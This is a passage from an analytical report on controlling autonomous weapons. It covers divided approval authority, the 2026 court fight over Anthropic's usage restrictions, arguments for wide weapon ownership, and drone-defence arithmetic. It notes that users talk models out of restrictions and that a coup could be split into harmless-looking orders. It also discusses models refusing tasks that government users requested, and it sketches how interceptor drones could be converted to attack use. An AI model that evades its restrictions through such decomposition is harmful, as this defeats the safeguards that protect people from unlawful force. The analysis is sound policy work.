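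The second remedy is to buy from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of delivering weapons with a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 1% chance that the whole force is compromised. If three suppliers each provide a third of the weapons, that chance falls to one in a million, but the chance that at least one supplier's weapons are compromised rises to about 3%, by the many-holders formula. Using three suppliers is therefore safer only if the uncompromised two-thirds of the force would fight back. It also fails if all three suppliers used the same company's AI to write their software, which is why Forethought wants the AI behind the weapons to come from different developers too.

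The proposal's shared oversight covers both governments and AI companies. Legislators from every major party, auditors and many company employees would know what the most capable systems can do and who is using them. Auditors would examine a model's internal workings and training data for hidden goals. Engineers would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could later check whether someone had altered the model. This oversight spreads knowledge of the systems rather than access to weapons, and Forethought says that military capabilities should not be shared widely.

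The remaining safeguard is AI that refuses unlawful orders, which would do part of what the conscripts did in Algeria. The report notes that armies currently design their AI systems only to follow instructions and leave questions of legality to human operators. It also proposes a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. But whoever controls an army's off-switch can disarm the country, so authority over it would have to be divided as well.

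A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might also be strong enough to remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes this but argues that many people who would seize an easy opportunity would never work for years to create one. Safeguards that already exist and impose little burden are also harder to abolish without raising suspicion.

### Slower command and unreliable refusals

Every extra approval takes time and gives a lawful order another chance to be blocked. Suppose that each official, independently of the others, has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unlawful order and a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a lawful one.

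| Who must approve | Chance that an unlawful order goes through | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 5% |
| Any two of three officials | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three officials | 0.1% | 14% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the design matters. Giving all three officials a veto stops nearly all unlawful orders but also blocks one lawful order in seven. Requiring approval from any two of the three stops more unlawful orders and blocks fewer lawful ones than relying on a single official. The benefit shrinks if the officials aren't really independent, for example because one president appointed them all or because they all rely on the same AI adviser.

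Even a two-person rule is too slow for an interceptor that has a few seconds to meet an incoming drone. Supporters of divided authority can answer that one interceptor is not enough to overthrow a government. Forethought suggests requiring more approvals when an order changes the strategic objective of a large group of weapons. A lieutenant could then defend a base at once, while sending a thousand machines into the capital would take several signatures. This seems sensible, but an enemy who knew the rule would try to kill the signatories or jam their communications. Governments would therefore need substitutes, and someone plotting a coup could try to fill those posts with allies.

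Relying on the AI itself to refuse orders has other problems. Users have regularly talked models out of their restrictions, and a commander could split a coup into orders that each look harmless, such as moving vehicles, closing a road and guarding a building. A model that refuses too much could also get soldiers killed. Forethought admits that making models robust against determined users may be fundamentally difficult, and recommends more cautious deployment where testing shows that models are not robust.

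### Who writes the rules

"Obey the law" is a poor instruction for an autonomous force when people disagree about who the lawful authority is, because the force must first decide whom to obey. In September 1993, Russian President Boris Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, and parliament declared his vice-president the new president. The army hesitated, then sided with Yeltsin and shelled the parliament building, which troops had declined to storm two years earlier.

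Forethought considers several ways to handle such cases and finds each of them dangerous. If the AI follows what the people who wrote its rules intended, they gain enormous power, since they may have had intentions that nobody can find in the text. If it defers to a committee or a court, that body could stage the coup. If it interprets the text for itself, someone may find a loophole that no one anticipated. Forethought has no clean solution, and its firmest advice is to test both rules and models against as many strange cases as possible before deployment.

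That leaves open who should write the rules. A legislature has the best democratic claim to write them, but it is slow, and the president's party may control it. The military knows the work but would be writing limits on itself. An AI company is unelected, but it knows how its model behaves and can write restrictions into a contract or train them into the model. The first serious dispute over these restrictions began with an AI company.

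### Anthropic's two refusals

Forethought described contracts between AI companies and governments as a particularly promising safeguard, partly because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. Within months, the US Department of War was trying to get Anthropic to change its terms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, since 2024. The terms for military users allowed analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but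 kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for his objections to fully autonomous weapons and to surveillance. In a public statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run them and offered to work with the department on improving it. His objection to surveillance was more political. He thought the law had fallen behind, because the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

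The department's position was that elected leaders, and the officials they appoint, decide how the military uses lawful tools. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. If so, an officer in an emergency might have had to wait to reach the company's chief executive. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage terms. Both descriptions may fit the same offer, since Anthropic could see an exception as a concession while the department saw it as having to ask permission.

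Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to agree. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour after that order, Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. By then OpenAI had announced an agreement to provide its models for classified work. The department could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could find another supplier within hours. Contractual safeguards of this kind therefore limit the department only as much as the terms of the least demanding capable supplier do.

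In the memo behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. This would be update control over a system in use. The district court found that Anthropic had no such power. Once the company has delivered a model, it can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The operator of a satellite service such as Starlink, by contrast, can cut off a customer. A new version of Claude is a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they use it. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its usage terms on the delivered model, so it had to trust the department to follow them.

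### Two courts and two statutes

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had punished it without a fair process. She also held that the first statute, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a military system, did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings, so its case rested on distrust of the company. Lin found that distrust unconvincing. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

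On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. This statute, a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers risks from "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's function by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive.

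The majority's argument about reliability followed from this. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas pointed out that Claude had already declined tasks government users requested, and that a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed an overseas military operation. He concluded that the company was willing and able to enforce its contract through training, so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". This could happen without a remote switch. Anthropic can't change a model it has delivered, but it trains the replacement and could add a new restriction then. The department could test for one, but no test covers every situation that might arise in a war.

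Lin had inferred much less from what appear to be the same incidents. The refusals happened at a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude while talking to a contractor, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. The rulings differ partly because the statute Lin applied requires a hostile motive and, on the majority's reading, the other does not. That doesn't explain the disagreement about free speech. Lin concluded that the government had punished a critic, while the majority, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), concluded that it had removed a supplier for refusing a contract term. Lin was also judging much broader measures,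 including the government-wide ban, that are harder to describe as a purchasing decision.

The appeals ruling makes it harder to rely on AI that refuses unlawful orders. If a supplier trained such refusals into a military model without the department's consent, the majority's reasoning would seem to let the department exclude that supplier too, because the motive for adding them doesn't matter. A model that refuses only illegal uses is compatible in principle with "all lawful uses". But someone has to decide in the moment what is legal, and a refusal gives little protection if the department's own lawyers can always overrule it. Such refusals would now be more secure if Congress or the department required them.

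Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the majority had given the department too much power, because any contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a label that Congress had meant for threats such as foreign sabotage. Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked the court to reconsider. Foretek (2026) reported on November 18, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, that the government had urged the full court to refuse. Two days later Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two uses in the court record. For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence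 work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere.

The courts did check the executive here, but cautiously. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict, and sided with the government. That may well be reasonable in a purchasing dispute, but it is less reassuring for anyone who relies on judges to restrain a leader who uses a war as an excuse to remove safeguards.

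### Whether a state can accept a supplier's veto

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that no state could accept what Anthropic wanted, whether or not the company was right about the weapons. In his view, laws bind people only when somebody can enforce them, and nobody can enforce them between states, so the countries with the strongest forces decide what happens. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that important, Thompson reasons, a company that keeps the final say over its use is building a power base that could rival the US military, and the government will either make the company subordinate or destroy it.

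Thompson also accepts the separate democratic argument that voters don't elect chief executives. He quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who says that terms such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are so unclear that whoever interprets them would end up making military decisions. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's position, because even specialists disagree about when a weapon counts as autonomous, and a supplier with a contractual ban would have a say in which weapons it covers.

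One reply is that declining to sell something is different from controlling the buyer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Lin's earlier ruling, from March, that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude". This reply is stronger when the department can easily switch suppliers, and it had OpenAI available at once. If only one company made AI good enough to win a war, its refusal would come much closer to a veto, and Thompson's prediction would become more plausible. Thayer (2026), siding with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

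Thompson's argument also depends on AI rivalling the US military, which he says current models obviously don't, so it can't show that the government needed to treat Anthropic as a danger in 2026. He is mostly predicting what states will do. Even if armed people won't tolerate a refusal, that doesn't make their reaction right. The same prediction would apply to a judge or a regiment that got in their way, and Thompson presumably wouldn't want soldiers to obey every order for that reason.

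Supporters of divided authority would object most to Thompson's treating the state as a single actor. In a coup, one part of the state turns on the rest, and a supplier who refuses to help the president might be protecting Congress. But the supplier could also be wrong or have ambitions of its own, and Forethought considers AI executives among the people most likely to attempt a coup. It would therefore be a mistake to make a company the main check. Thompson would prefer to address surveillance through new laws and stronger oversight by accountable officials, which is close to what Forethought asks of governments. A statute requiring several officers to approve any large autonomous operation would apply to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so the department couldn't avoid it by changing suppliers.

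## The case for wide ownership

Supporters of wide ownership want many independent holders of autonomous weapons, so that anyone who attacks or oppresses others has to expect armed resistance. They don't think it is enough to divide the authority to fire among many officials, because the state still holds every weapon. Citizens would have nothing to resist with if the officials all failed together, and small countries would be just as exposed to the great powers.

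Few writers argue directly for private ownership of autonomous weapons. The best arguments for wide ownership come from writing on other subjects, such as rifles, nuclear bombs, vaccines or the American right to bear arms. Some of these arguments would support private ownership, while others support only having more armed states.

### Orwell's rule

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an October 1945 essay for the British weekly *Tribune*, that governments tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance of freedom when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

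The rule depends on who can make the weapon. Orwell thought the flintlock musket made the American and French revolutions possible because almost any country could produce it. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could still make it and smugglers could carry it. Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Later weapons needed heavy industry. By Orwell's count, five states could fight a large-scale war in 1939 and only three in 1945. He expected the atomic bomb to continue the trend, because only three or four countries could afford to build one. Its owners would probably agree tacitly not to use it on each other, and would then be free to dominate everyone else.

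Orwell thought that only a way of fighting that didn't depend on huge industrial plants could reverse this. Small drones look like a good candidate. The most common type in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using its onboard camera. The technology blogger Austin Vernon writes in *Fighting for Survival* that these drones weigh only a few pounds and can fly 10 to 30 kilometres.

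An FPV drone is cheap, but it is less simple than a musket. Vernon says it depends on several things, including the operator's skill, a reliable radio link, logistics and freedom from production defects. In an earlier piece, *Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)* (2024), he argues that a competent drone force needs a supply chain, an assembly workshop and people who can adjust to jamming. He concludes that drones favour motivated groups over unmotivated ones, whichever side is attacking. A popular movement can recruit electricians and programmers even if it is nominally weak, while a corrupt army may struggle to respond. This claim is narrower than Orwell's, and it offers little support for the idea that drones empower isolated owners.

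Autonomy could make drones more like the musket, because a weapon that finds its own target needs less skill from its user and can keep working when its radio link fails. *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, who place autonomy mainly in the programs that combine sensor data and assign targets across hundreds of platforms. A village workshop could assemble the drones but probably couldn't write such a program. By Orwell's rule, the village benefits if anyone can copy the program, but if a few companies sell it and control its updates, the village's cheap drones will work only as long as those companies allow.

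Orwell also wrote that a simple weapon gives "claws to the weak" only "so long as there is no answer to it". A government can answer drones with jammers and guns, and can buy the same drones in far greater numbers. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that high-volume commercial markets increasingly drive military performance, and that the United States has fallen far behind China and other countries in drones, robots and batteries. Drones can be cheap partly because large factories make them, and Orwell thought that kind of industrial advantage favoured strong states.

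Orwell's supporters can reply that rebels don't need to win an open battle. A government that has to protect every patrol, police station and fuel lorry from drones may decide that ruling a hostile population isn't worth it. That seems right, but the argument concerns organised resistance by large numbers of people. Orwell himself thought that an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might instead have plunged the world back into barbarism.

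### More nuclear states

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argues for more nuclear-armed states. He says a state can prevent an attack in two ways. It can defend itself so well that an attack looks hopeless, or it can threaten a punishment so severe that even a successful attack isn't worth it. He uses "deterrence" only for the threat of punishment.

Waltz thinks that wars often start because leaders misjudge them. Before a conventional war, leaders can persuade themselves that they will win quickly or that defeat would be bearable. The prospect of nuclear retaliation removes that hope even if they can't predict the damage accurately, because it hardly matters whether their country would lose two cities or ten. The threat is also believable, because a state usually cares more about keeping its own territory than an invader cares about taking it. Waltz expected the world to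 have ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states one day, and thought this might make war less likely if the weapons spread slowly.

Waltz also thought unstable governments were unlikely to build nuclear weapons, because a weapons programme takes years of steady administration and such governments struggle to survive from month to month. If a nuclear state did fall into civil war, he doubted that any faction would find a use for the bomb. In later editions he claimed that nuclear weapons make weak states, including Iraq, especially cautious. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest, compares this picture to safety nets beneath safety nets. The last net is Waltz's view that if deterrence failed, a few well-chosen warheads would probably bring both sides to their senses, which nobody has ever tested.

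Scott Sagan replied to Waltz in their book-length debate, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz treats a state as one actor that weighs what it stands to gain and lose. Sagan looks at the organisations that handle the weapons, which follow fixed routines, protect their own interests and don't always do what a sensible leader would want. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for instance, the US Air Force fitted nuclear warheads to missiles at its test base in California. It then launched another missile from the same base over the Pacific in a scheduled test. Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

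Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) jokes that Waltz's debate with Sagan is unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time. The many-holders formula expresses the same idea. Waltz could answer that the formula depends on p, the yearly chance of a disaster, and that fear of retaliation lowers p for every holder. But fear does much more to prevent deliberate attacks than to prevent accidents or stop an officer from following an out-of-date procedure.

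Sagan's argument applies to autonomous weapons better than Waltz's does. An autonomous weapon follows its routine with no one there to notice that circumstances have changed, so a scheduled launch in the middle of a crisis is the sort of mistake to expect. Waltz's argument depends on the threat of a punishment that no leader could accept. He says himself that conventional threats deter poorly because the damage is "distant, limited, and problematic", and most drone attacks fit that description. A huge swarm might not, but it would cost more than small holders can afford.

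Waltz's argument doesn't support private ownership either, because it concerns nuclear powers that have cities to lose and can't hide from retaliation. A private owner may have little to lose. The part of his work that does support ownership by small holders is his "defensive ideal", in which defences are so obviously strong that nobody tries to overcome them.

### Defence without a central authority

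Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants cheap defence for everyone. He calls his view "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. According to ZN.UA's *The shield must be cheaper than the sword*, he set out the idea in November 2023, and he sorts technologies by whether they make attack or defence easier. He claims that freedom survives more easily where defence is cheaper than attack.

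Buterin argues that people who can easily protect themselves don't have to hand so much power to a protector. Mountains helped Switzerland stay independent, and he hopes technology can do something similar for people without such natural defences. Like Forethought, he thinks AI surveillance and robot armies could let a tiny group rule a country. He therefore worries about plans to save the world by giving a few people extreme and secret power, even when those people mean well.

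In a later essay, which CryptoRank quotes, Buterin says he wants to shift the balance towards defence without "handing over more power to centralized authorities". His answer to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, is to make defensive technology keep pace with offence, make it available to everyone, and require companies to share more of their technology. This would make potential victims harder to hurt, whereas Bostrom's remedy would make a few authorities much stronger. Buterin's remedy would be better wherever it worked, but it fails for a weapon against which nobody can find an affordable defence.

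Buterin mostly recommends non-weapon technology, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, encryption, secure software and infrastructure that keeps running when supply chains break. He has expressed unease about enthusiasm for military technology, because it rests on the assumption that the strongest country will always be on the right side. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for fully autonomous weapons, he supported the company. DL News' *Vitalik Buterin backs Anthropic in White House clash* quotes him calling such weapons and mass privacy violations "two things we all want less of". So d/acc supports private ownership of shelters, sensors and perhaps jammers, but using it to defend private autonomous guns goes well beyond Buterin's position.

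Buterin concedes that decentralised groups are bad at deciding how to respond to someone who does harm. Mob justice is the standard example. A decision to shoot is also of this kind, and nobody can reverse it. Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* records a further doubt from a reading group that discussed his later essays. Members read him as accepting a world in which individuals can do more damage, and hoping that communities will watch for misuse and trace it. Some thought the world had become too complex for anyone to control, whether states or communities.

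A shift towards defence may not help unless it is large. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because they can stay safe with few weapons. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be short and do relatively little damage. The states do worst between these extremes, where they need large arsenals to keep the peace and fight large wars when it fails. In this model, an invention that reduced a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one could make both states worse off. The result concerns two states rather than thousands of private owners, but supporters of d/acc need an answer to it.

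### A right to a robot bodyguard

Dan Terzian comes closest to defending private ownership directly. In *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms* (2013), he asks whether a robotic weapon can count as one of the "Arms" that the Second Amendment to the US Constitution allows people to keep and bear. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. Some lawyers have read the ruling as covering only weapons that a person can carry in their hands. Terzian replies that *Heller* created no such requirement and that the Constitution offers little basis for one. He thought that robotic weapons did not yet qualify as arms in 2013, but that the law did not, and should not, prevent them from qualifying later.

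*Heller* protects weapons in common use, so the timing of a ban on armed robots is unusually important. A ban passed before many people own them may keep them from ever coming into common use, but owners would have a much better claim to protection if a company had already sold a million. American supporters of state control therefore have a reason to act early, even while the robots are still too clumsy to worry about.

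Terzian's other argument relies on "auxiliary" rights, which people need to exercise a right they already have. In *Ezell v. City of Chicago*, a federal appeals court ruled against the city's ban on firing ranges, since a right to own a gun means little to someone who can't practise with it. Terzian argues that the Second Amendment similarly includes a right to employ a bodyguard, whether human or robot. But a human bodyguard can usually tell a mugger from a stranger reaching for a phone, and a robot that can't do so reliably is more like a trap than a bodyguard.

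In the 1960s an Iowa couple set a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it badly injured a man stealing old bottles and jars. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of damages to the thief. It held that an owner may not use a mechanical device to inflict deadly force that would be unlawful if the owner were there in person. The shotgun, like a landmine, was an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. The ruling would forbid a robot that shoots every intruder, but not necessarily one that protects people from a murderer.

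Szymanski (2021), in *"Gunba Control" The Constitutionality of Semi-Automatic Robotic Weapons*, applies *Heller* to an armed drone that guards the outside of a house, a robot dog that accompanies its owner in public, and a "Gunba" that stays indoors. He concludes only that the Second Amendment could conceivably protect a semi-autonomous robot designed for use inside the home, which falls far short of a right to own a swarm. Even a constitutional right to own a weapon wouldn't show that wide ownership makes people safer.

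### The small state's case

A country of two million people can't match a large neighbour's air force or number of conscripts. Cheap autonomous weapons could reduce both disadvantages. If one operator can launch dozens of drones, population size matters less. Drones that can finish an attack without a radio link keep working when the invader jams radio signals. If the country makes its own drones, it doesn't need an ally's permission to use them in a crisis.

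The small state can deter an invader it couldn't defeat if it can inflict heavy enough losses in the first thirty kilometres that the invader's leaders decide against the war. This is Waltz's dissuasion by defence. The war in Ukraine gives this plan some support. In *Austin Vernon on drones and defense (from my email)*, from March 2024, Vernon observed that drones made movement near the front very difficult, which limits how much territory an army can take.

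The same weapons have also helped armies advance. In 2020, Azerbaijan used drones to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences and retook a large part of the territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. This is one of the cases that led Vernon to stop asking whether drones favour attackers or defenders. A small state may also depend on foreign parts and software, so its supplier could gain the veto that the state hoped to take away from its allies.

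The small state's argument and Waltz's support only more armed states. Orwell's supports small nations and popular uprisings, though he wasn't writing about individuals who each keep a weapon for their own purposes. Buterin's supports private defences that mostly can't kill. Only Terzian's and Szymanski's arguments would protect private armed robots, and they address what one country's law allows, not whether the results would be good. An argument for wide private ownership of autonomous weapons therefore still needs a reason to expect good results, and the usual one is that large numbers of small weapons help defenders more than attackers.

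### How the balance changes with scale

The offence–defence balance is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with how much it costs to prevent the attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that two sides can change this balance just by buying more of what they already have. The balance is therefore not fixed for each weapon, although people often talk as if walls always favour defence and missiles always favour offence.

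They illustrate this with an invasion. An attacker can cross a border at any of ten points, and the defender spreads its troops evenly because it doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose. The attacker concentrates its troops at as few points as possible. To break through at a point, it must outnumber the defenders there by more than two to one, but only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. If that limit is 1,000 soldiers, their formula gives these results for armies of equal size.

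| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

In the first row, the attacker sends all 1,000 soldiers against 100 defenders and loses 200, two for each defender. At first, larger armies help the attacker break through in more places, because the border is still thinly held. Eventually the defender has enough troops everywhere, and the attacker can't respond by packing more soldiers into the same spot. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also find it in cyberattacks, where both sides search for flaws in the same software. While each side has found only a few flaws, the attacker probably knows some that the defender has missed, but it has little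 left to exploit once the defender has found and repaired nearly all of them.

They argue that the pattern may also hold for defence against drone swarms, but probably not for missile defence. Even if it does hold for swarms, many small weapons would favour defenders only above some level of investment, and nobody knows what that level is. Below it, buying more drones for both sides makes the world more dangerous.

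The model also represents the defender as a single planner who spreads troops evenly along the whole border. With separate private owners, rich companies would protect their own sites very well, poor towns would have nothing, and the attacker would go where the defence was thinnest. Private buyers might still fill some gaps that the state can't afford to cover, which is probably the best practical argument for letting them buy defences. But a factory's interceptors may only divert the attack to a neighbouring factory.

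### A saturation example

Suppose a defence can engage up to C = 100 drones during a raid and stops 90% of those it engages. If A drones attack, the number that get through is A − 0.9 × min(A, C).

| Attacking drones | Drones the defence can engage | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| 200 | 200 | 180 | 20 |

If only the attack doubles, the number of drones that get through rises elevenfold, from 10 to 110, because the defence has nothing left to stop the second hundred. The 90% success rate is then a poor measure of how safe the target is. If the defence doubles as well, 20 drones get through. That is still 10% of the attack, but people on the ground face twice as many explosions.

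The defender in this example gets only one shot at each drone, so it never reaches the stage at which scale would help it. With spare interceptors and enough time, it could fire once at all 200 drones, see which 20 were still flying, and fire again only at drones that survived. It would then need about 211 shots to reduce the number that get through to 10. If the drones arrive too quickly for it to check, it has to assign two interceptors to many of them in advance and needs about 311 shots for the same result, so early warning would save it about 100 interceptors.

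Splitting a defence among many owners protects against a central failure, but makes it easier for an attacker to overwhelm one place if the other owners don't help. Suppose ten towns each own a defence that can engage ten drones and stop nine of them. If the attacker sends 100 drones against one town, and the others are too far away or unwilling to help, 91 get through. A shared defence with the same success rate that could engage all 100 at any of the towns would let through ten. However, no single fault or strike on a headquarters can disable all the separate defences. If the attacker sends ten drones to each town, they do as well as the shared defence when it works and far better when it fails.

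The example leaves out cost. Suppose an attack drone costs $30,000, an interceptor drone $3,000 and an air-defence missile $3 million. These are round figures, but the drone prices are close to those usually given in press reports on Ukraine. A raid by 200 drones costs the attacker $6 million. Firing one interceptor drone at each costs $600,000, while firing one missile at each costs $600 million. Either defence might stop 90% of the drones, but the defender could keep it up every night only with interceptor drones. A defender should still sometimes fire a missile at a drone, if the drone is about to destroy a power station that costs more than the missile, but doing so risks running out of missiles.

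The example also assumes that the drones attack a defended place. If a country has 1,000 electrical substations and wants to be able to engage 100 drones at each, it needs 100,000 interceptors, which cost $300 million even at $3,000 apiece. The attacker needs only 100 drones, for $3 million, and can choose the target on the day. The defender then spends 100 times as much as the attacker, even though each interceptor costs a tenth as much as a drone. A low price per interceptor therefore doesn't prove that defence is cheap overall, although mobile teams and good radar can greatly reduce the number of interceptors needed, because one team can cover several substations.

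### Interception in Ukraine

Ukraine shows how much drone interception depends on geography. In March 2024 Vernon estimated that Ukraine was shooting down about 98% of the Russian drones that had to fly a long way over its territory, but perhaps 60% to 70% of those aimed at places nearer the front, such as Odesa. He wrote that the early months of the drone campaign had been terrible for Ukraine, until it organised mobile teams to hunt the drones. Near the front, these teams didn't have enough time or space.

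These were one commentator's estimates, and they are too old to describe the defences of 2026, but distance still helps the defender, and small states have less of it. Ukraine is the largest country entirely within Europe, so a drone heading for a western city may spend hours over land where defenders can shoot at it. A country fifty kilometres wide would face conditions more like Odesa's everywhere.

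More recently, Choussat (2026) wrote in an essay on drone warfare that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, but that drones have still been strategically decisive in Ukraine. The figure includes drones that lose their signal as well as those that guns or interceptors destroy, so it isn't an interception rate. At that rate an attacker needs four drones for each one that arrives, which is affordable if the drones cost a few hundred dollars each and the target is a tank.

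Choussat expects the defenders' success to fall. Many defences exploit a drone's need for a human pilot, a satellite signal or a radio link, and an autonomous drone can operate without them. Jamming is attractive because one jammer can stop many drones without using ammunition. If it stops working, defenders have to hit each drone physically or destroy its electronics. Autonomy also helps interceptors, which can chase a target faster than a human pilot could steer them, so the overall effect is unclear. But today's interception rates are an unreliable guide to a world full of autonomous drones, because they depend partly on defences that those drones are built to avoid.

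Countries with expensive arsenals are particularly vulnerable to cheap weapons. Ferguson writes that American weapons often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they are meant to attack or defend against. Missiles cost millions of dollars each, and factories make only hundreds or thousands of each type a year. Ukraine has turned to small interceptor drones for this reason. If these interceptors stay cheap and can catch faster autonomous drones, the case for wide ownership will be much stronger.

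### Whether a defensive drone stays defensive

Even if interceptors favour the defender, wide ownership is safe only if owners can't easily turn them into something else. An interceptor already has the parts of an attack drone: motors, a camera, a processor, software that steers it into a moving object, and often a small explosive charge. Changing its target profile from "drone" to "car" might take some new training data and a few days of testing. Camera drones are harder to convert, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) that people can turn even these into lethal autonomous weapons with open-source AI and light onboard processors. He also argues that once somebody has adapted the software, its worldwide spread is inevitable.

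Manufacturers could make conversion harder by requiring a digital signature for every program, restricting flight to a fixed area and having the drone ignore anything on the ground. These restrictions would stop a careless owner and probably an angry one with no technical skill, but a determined owner could replace the control board and keep the airframe. The manufacturer would also need to keep control of software updates to fix weaknesses in these restrictions, which would give it power over every customer's defences. People who want wide ownership because they distrust central authority might object to that.

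Physical limits are harder to remove than software limits. An interceptor with three minutes of battery life can't reach the next town, whatever program it runs. One that rams its target and carries no explosive is still dangerous to a person, but much less so to a building. A designer could also leave out the equipment for finding targets, so that the interceptor depends on a ground radar controlled by the air force. Kyiv Independent's *'Opening up air defense market'* (2026) reports that Ukraine's company-run air defence units act under air force coordination, which is a similar restriction. Those units remain under centralised control, which isn't what Orwell's admirers have in mind.

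All of these limits also make the interceptor less effective. Three minutes of battery life leaves little time for a second attempt, and dependence on a radar gives the enemy a target. Buyers under attack will ask for longer range and more independence, and manufacturers who want their business will provide them.

Who uses an interceptor also matters as much as how it is built. An army that can shoot down every drone above its tanks can advance more safely, so a purely defensive weapon can make an invasion easier. Nets over roads, shelters, spare transformers and acoustic sensors that warn of approaching drones are much harder to misuse. A government could let anyone buy them with little worry about the buyer, but they wouldn't make a dictator afraid of his own citizens.

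## The case for prohibiting the most dangerous types

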